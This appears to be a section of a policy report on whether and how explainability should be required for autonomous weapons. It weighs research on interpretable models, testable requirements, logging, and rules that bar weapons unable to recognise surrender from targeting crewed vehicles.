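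The experts can put "traceable" and "explainable" back into the text in 2027, but they will have to argue about the wording without knowing whether it will be binding. Some governments may accept stronger language because they assume it will stay voluntary, while others may resist it in case it becomes binding.

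## Which explanations to require, for whom and when

A government can write rules for the weapons it buys before the Geneva talks resume. It has to decide whether those rules should require explanations at all, because there is a good case that soldiers have little use for explanations.

### The case against a general requirement

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) argues that explainability helps the engineers who design and repair weapons much more than it helps the soldiers who use them.

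Many autonomous weapons contain no AI that needs explaining. An anti-radiation missile homes in on signals from radars and jammers, and a close-in defence gun reacts mainly to the speed and heading of approaching objects. A soldier who can predict when such a weapon will go wrong can use it responsibly without knowing why. Wood adds that opacity may be harmless even in a sophisticated system if the system is unlikely to attack the wrong target, as with AI pilots that fight other jets at close range.

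If nobody supervises a weapon after release, explanations have no value during use. Reading them beforehand would not help much either, because the software's behaviour may depend on the angle of approach, the temperature and the light. A full set of explanations would be too long to use, and a short one would leave out conditions the weapon might meet.

Explanations can even do harm when somebody is supervising. Wood cites an example from Rudin in which nearly identical heat maps "explained" why a picture of a dog might show a husky and why it might show a transverse flute. Fuller explanations take longer to read. Even a good explanation might persuade an army that anyone who can read explanations can run any system, and the army might then train people less. Wood fears that explainability could become a "check box" that lets armies deploy weapons nobody can reliably predict.

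Wood would prefer soldiers to know their weapons as handlers know their dogs. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, including one for when there might be food and a faster, more frantic one for when he knows there is. A written guide would hardly help a stranger, who would have no baseline for judging what counts as faster or more frantic.

Wood's argument is convincing about explanations during the munition's flight, but the comparison with dogs is weaker. Wood has watched Buddy on many walks, whereas the munition destroys itself in its first real attack. Its handler can practise with identical copies, but will learn how they respond to surrender only if the exercises include staged surrenders. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set cautious targeting parameters, but rules have to work for armies that are in a hurry or would rather not know how their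 weapons behave.

### The case for requiring explanations

*Algorithmic fog of war* argues that states cannot meet their duties under the law of armed conflict with fully opaque weapons. Reviewers have to judge whether a weapon can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and no test covers every situation, so they need some idea of what the software relies on. Commanders have to foresee what an attack will do. Investigators have to find the cause of a wrongful attack, because every weapon running the same software may repeat it. The article also warns that opacity can shield designers and users, since it is hard to punish people for results they could not foresee.

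The article argues, as Wood does, that commanders should not have to interpret software in the field. Engineers should do that work during development and pass on what they learn as plain instructions. According to the article, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 happened partly because the developers had not looked hard enough for weaknesses, so the crews did not know about them.

Article 36, a British non-profit that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapon reviews, wants to make this a legal requirement. In December 2020 it published *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, which argues that people who cannot understand how a weapon works cannot predict outcomes well or hold anyone properly accountable. Requiring explicability would prohibit some kinds of system, give weapon reviewers something to check, and help courts judge the use of systems that remained legal.

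It is unclear whether such a rule would prohibit the munition in the example strike. The munition dives if the vehicle scores above 0.85. That threshold is easy to explain, but the neural network that produces the score is not. If explaining the threshold were enough, the rule would allow the munition even though it would still attack crews that had surrendered.

Wood and the supporters of an explainability requirement both want engineers to understand the software and commanders to understand its limits. A single rule that weapons must be "explainable" would encourage the box-ticking that Wood fears, so it is better to write a separate requirement for each group that needs an explanation.

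### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Armies might also object that explainable models are less accurate. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes whether this trade-off exists as contentious. Some researchers think readable models lose accuracy because they are simple, while others think the loss seldom appears in practice. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises Rudin's view that readable models can usually match the accuracy of opaque ones, and that the main drawback is the extra time specialists must spend on them.

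The evidence for Rudin's view is strongest for tabular data, such as medical or financial records. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier comparison that found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability. They also tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods designed to produce very simple models took much longer to train, but they did not test opaque models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared an opaque model with a readable one and found that the readable one performed slightly worse. Given one positive and one negative case, the opaque model ranked them correctly 91.7% of the time and the readable model 90.0%.

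The munition has to interpret images, and the loss varies more for that task. Researchers often use a "concept bottleneck". The software first scores an image for named concepts, such as "tracks" or "long barrel", then identifies the object from those scores alone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) and *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with classifiers that skip the concepts.

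| Task | With named concepts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kinds of object, best image encoder (Tapli and colleagues) | 96.1% | 96.6% |
| 365 kinds of place, older encoder (Tapli and colleagues) | 35.4% | 47.3% |
| 1,000 kinds of object (Zhang and colleagues) | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| The same 1,000 kinds, with simulated sensor faults and bad weather (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.2% | 56.7% |

The loss ranges from half a percentage point to twelve, so an army should measure it on the weapon's own task. It should also check which mistakes become more common. If the munition's recognition rate fell from 97% to 93%, it would attack about 39 fewer of the 980 fighting vehicles in the earlier example. That would be a military disadvantage, but it wouldn't wrong anyone. It would be much worse if the munition began to attack tractors.

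A more serious problem is that a model can look readable when it isn't. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concept names with random strings of letters, or with terms from Roman law, and models of one common design still identified more than 85% of objects correctly. These models compute concept scores as weighted sums of the image data, then compute the final answer as a weighted sum of those scores. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one, so the model can give correct answers regardless of what the concepts mean. When the researchers added a step that prevented this, meaningless concepts lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, as one would expect if the model used the concepts' meanings.

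Bad images can also make explanations unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found that the most severe image faults changed the top-ranked concept in 82% to 91% of images on the 1,000-object task. The models still produced explanations, with no sign of the fault. If dust covered the munition's lens, an officer might read "tracks, turret, long barrel" and have no way of knowing that the concepts came from noise.

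An army would face this trade-off between accuracy and readability only if it insisted on a readable model. Surrender tests, a list of the weapon's limits and good records don't change the model, so they don't reduce its accuracy.

### Writing requirements that somebody can test

*In Terms of Explainability* treats a system as explainable only to a particular group, in a particular context and about a particular matter. The requirement "the munition must be explainable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies all three.

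*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents a guide to writing explainability requirements, based on earlier research, interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners. The survey was small, but the advice is sensible. Each requirement should cover one thing, allow only one reading, include a measurable test, and state who acts, when, and with what result. The guide warns against words such as "appropriate", which the Pentagon's directive and NATO's principles both rely on.

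A good requirement for the munition would be: "Before first releasing the munition, a commander shall predict whether it would attack in 20 unfamiliar scenes, at least five of them surrenders, and get 18 right with no mistakes about surrender." An army might choose other numbers, but an inspector could check whether each commander had passed. "Users shall have an appropriate understanding of the system" is a poor requirement because it gives the inspector no test to apply.

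Obaidi and colleagues left correctness out of their guide, although the practitioners rated it highly, because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement meets a real need. For example, a requirement to explain vehicle scores would not address surrender, however well it was written. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends consulting representatives of everyone the system affects. An army cannot consult the crews it may attack, but it could ask former prisoners of war how they surrendered and what went wrong.

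The table sets out requirements for the people who need explanations at each stage.

| Who and when | Question to answer | Acceptable answer | Acceptance test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer, before approval | What does the software rely on, and what does it ignore? | Test results, with causal explanations of mistakes | Change one fact at a time, such as adding a white flag, and check whether the output changes as predicted | Testing only facts the software already uses |
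| Legal reviewer, before approval | When would its attacks be unlawful? | A list of relevant facts it cannot detect, with restrictions | Independent testers look for facts missing from the list | One overall accuracy figure |
| Commander, before release | What will it get wrong here, today? | One or two pages in plain words | Predict its behaviour in unfamiliar scenes, including surrenders | A warning on page 212 |
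| Operator, during use | Is there a reason to stop this attack? | A clear picture, the time left, and a reminder of what the software cannot detect | Call off staged wrongful attacks at realistic speed | Scores and heat maps that use up the available seconds |
| Investigator, afterwards | What happened, and who decided what? | Full records, and software the investigator can run | Reconstruct a practice strike from the records alone | The only records were on board |
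| Victims and relatives, afterwards | Why did this happen, and who answers for it? | A plain account of the human decisions and the software's part | An outsider who reads it can say who decided what, and where to complain | "The target matched the profile" |

The investigator has the most demanding technical needs. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes between explanations that come from the process behind a decision and explanations constructed afterwards by observing the system from outside. A reader may be unable to tell them apart, but only the first kind is good enough for establishing fault. Sheh and Monteath also want explanations to cover how training produced a mistake. If a military system mistakes a turtle for a weapon, a map of the pixels that most influenced the decision explains little about where the system will make the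 same mistake again, but the training data might reveal this. A complete account of this kind is rarely possible for neural networks, so the makers should at least state how they produced each explanation and keep the training data and software for the investigator to test.

An army could adopt a standard from civilian law for its explanations to the crew's relatives. According to Tech Policy Press, the European Union's AI Act refers to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The Act excludes military systems, so the relatives could not rely on it.

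### What to log

Because the munition destroys itself when it attacks, an army should keep these records somewhere else:

- **Before release:** the software version, target profile, threshold, area and period; the commander's name and reasons; the manual he received; and any intelligence about surrenders.
- **In flight:** the time, position, image and score for every vehicle the munition considers, including those it does not attack.
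- **At the attack:** the last images before impact, the state of the radio link, and any order to stop.
- **Afterwards:** a sealed copy outside the unit's control, with a record of everyone who opens or changes it.

The log should include the vehicles that the munition does not attack, because otherwise nobody can work out how often it fails to attack a lawful target. If the enemy jams the radio, the flight records may be lost, but the records made before release will survive, and they contain most of the human decisions.

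Good logs would have helped an investigator after the example strike, but not the crew.

### A list of what the weapon cannot detect

Because the munition lacks moral understanding, it cannot work out what to do in a case that nobody planned for, so somebody has to think of such cases before release. The makers should also give every reviewer and commander a written list of morally relevant facts that the munition cannot detect, and the army should pair each fact with a restriction on use or a named person who must check for it.

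This is how the list might begin for the munition, assuming that it detects only the shape and heat of vehicles.

| Fact it cannot detect | Restriction on use | Or a named person who must check |
|---|---|---|
| The crew is surrendering | Attack only uncrewed vehicles | An observer with live video who can call off the attack |
| The crew is wounded and defenceless | Do not release it where recent fighting has disabled vehicles | The same observer |
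| The vehicle is an armoured ambulance | Keep it away from medical routes | An officer who confirms that day's routes |
| Civilians are close by | Use it only where there are none | An intelligence officer who confirms this just before release |

An observer who is named as responsible for an attack also needs a clear picture of it, enough time and the authority to stop it. Without these, the observer would only be a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

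No list of this kind can be complete, for the same reason that nobody can write down every principle of good moral judgement. The safest default is to assume that the weapon cannot detect something until somebody has tested whether it can. A new kind of surrender, such as a crew surrendering by radio, then belongs on the list automatically.

Makers can shorten the list by adding detectors. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard image-recognition program finding red cross markings on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. It also proposes detecting basic signs of surrender, including electronic beacons, and describes such problems as ranging from easy to difficult but not impossible. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) suggests training a classifier on battlefield videos that cover a wide range of situations, with equal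 amounts of day and night footage. The classifier would learn to recognise people taking part in combat and treat everyone else as protected, which is safer than listing every way of being out of the fight.

An item should come off the list only after demanding tests. A detector that misses one surrender in 100 has about a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of completing 299 independent test scenes without a miss. A perfect result in 299 scenes is therefore fairly good evidence that a detector misses fewer than one in 100, but only for surrenders like those tested. A detector that passed with white flags would need another 299 scenes with raised hands.

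### Restricting a weapon instead of explaining it

UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes three widely accepted ways of controlling autonomous weapons: limiting the weapon itself, limiting where people use it, and having people interact with it during use. None of these necessarily requires explaining the software. If an army uses an opaque weapon only against incoming missiles over empty sea, it can be confident that the weapon will not kill a surrendering crew, even if nobody knows how the weapon recognises a missile.

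*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* supports this approach, arguing that a weapon is reliable only for a given task, in a given place, with a given user. An anti-radiation missile generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where both are present, it may "predictably misbehave", and the fault lies with the user.

Restricting a weapon's use still requires knowing what the weapon does. Someone has to know that the missile does not distinguish civilian transmitters from others before anyone can decide to keep it away from civilian ones. Tests can show this without explaining how the missile's software works.

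Having a person interact with the weapon is the hardest control to maintain. As Blycha and colleagues point out, autonomous military systems may operate where communications fail and may act faster than a commander can intervene. In those conditions, the army has to rely on limits on the weapon and on where it is used.

### Which requirement would have saved the crew?

| Requirement | Effect on the example strike | Main cost |
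|---|---|---|
| Attack only uncrewed vehicles | Would have prevented it | Performance: the munition loses most of its targets |
| An observer who can call off attacks | Would have prevented it if the flag was visible in time | Performance: the enemy can jam the link, and each attack needs a person's attention |
| Surrender tests before approval | Might have prevented it, if someone had acted on the results | Time: staging hundreds of surrenders delays the weapon |
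| Prediction test for commanders | Might have prevented it, if he did not already know the limit | Time: training and repeat tests after updates |
| Logs | Would only have made it traceable | Secrecy: they reveal sensors and tactics |
| Plain account for relatives | Would only have explained it | Secrecy and embarrassment |
| Readable model | Would probably have changed nothing | Accuracy, and specialists' time |

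The prediction test would have made sure that the commander knew about the problem with surrender. That might have been enough in the original version of the strike, where it is unclear whether anyone had told him, but not in the careful version, where he already knew. Only a restriction on targets, or a person who could see the flag and stop the attack, would have dealt with an unexpected surrender.

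Requiring an observer who can call off attacks would let many more fighting vehicles escape. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them with surrendering crews, the radio link works 80% of the time and the munition may not attack without it. Suppose also that the observer notices 80% of surrenders and never calls off an attack on a crew that is still fighting. The munition would then kill about three surrendering crews instead of 19, but another 190 fighting vehicles would escape, almost all of them because of jamming. That is about 12 vehicles for each crew spared. The surrender detector described earlier spared nearly as many crews and let only 48 vehicles escape. These rates are invented, but they show why an army might prefer a good detector to an observer, and why it should first have to prove that the detector is good.

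The army has reason to keep the details secret, since an enemy who learned exactly how a detector worked could fake surrenders. But it can show them to cleared reviewers and investigators, and tell the relatives only what the weapon could not do and who decided to use it. There seems to be less reason to hide the list from the army's own commanders.

### The stricter answer

A simpler rule would make most of these explanations unnecessary. It would bar weapons that cannot recognise surrender from targeting people or crewed vehicles, however well their makers could explain the weapons.

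The rule has a good legal basis. *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) sets out the duties to safeguard anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender and to do everything feasible to verify that targets are not protected. The rule is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can read the target profile without understanding the software. It does not depend on a commander's guess about where crews might surrender. It goes further than the ICRC's proposals, which would still allow autonomous attacks on crewed tanks.

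It would also prohibit many weapons, including anti-vehicle mines and naval mines that attack submarines, because they cannot recognise surrender. Defensive systems could still shoot down missiles by themselves, but not crewed aircraft. An army that could no longer use the munition might use artillery instead, which cannot recognise surrender either and may kill more civilians.

*Reliability Standards* rejects blanket conclusions of this kind. It compares an autonomous system that clears an enemy trench within a narrow area and time to shelling the trench, which requires no new judgement while the shells are falling. The comparison is fair if the weapon immediately attacks a trench that a commander has just observed, but much less fair for a munition that searches 24 square kilometres for 40 minutes, because far more can change between the commander's decision and the attack.

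The strict rule therefore seems right as a default, with exceptions that an army has to justify. It could allow an autonomous attack on people or crewed vehicles if the army showed that the people attacked would have no realistic chance to surrender before the weapon struck, as with a jet closing on a ship at high speed. It could also allow an attack that a person with a clear view could call off. The munition in the example strike meets neither condition. Its army could add an observer, but then couldn't use the munition where the enemy jams the radio, which is where an autonomous weapon is most useful.
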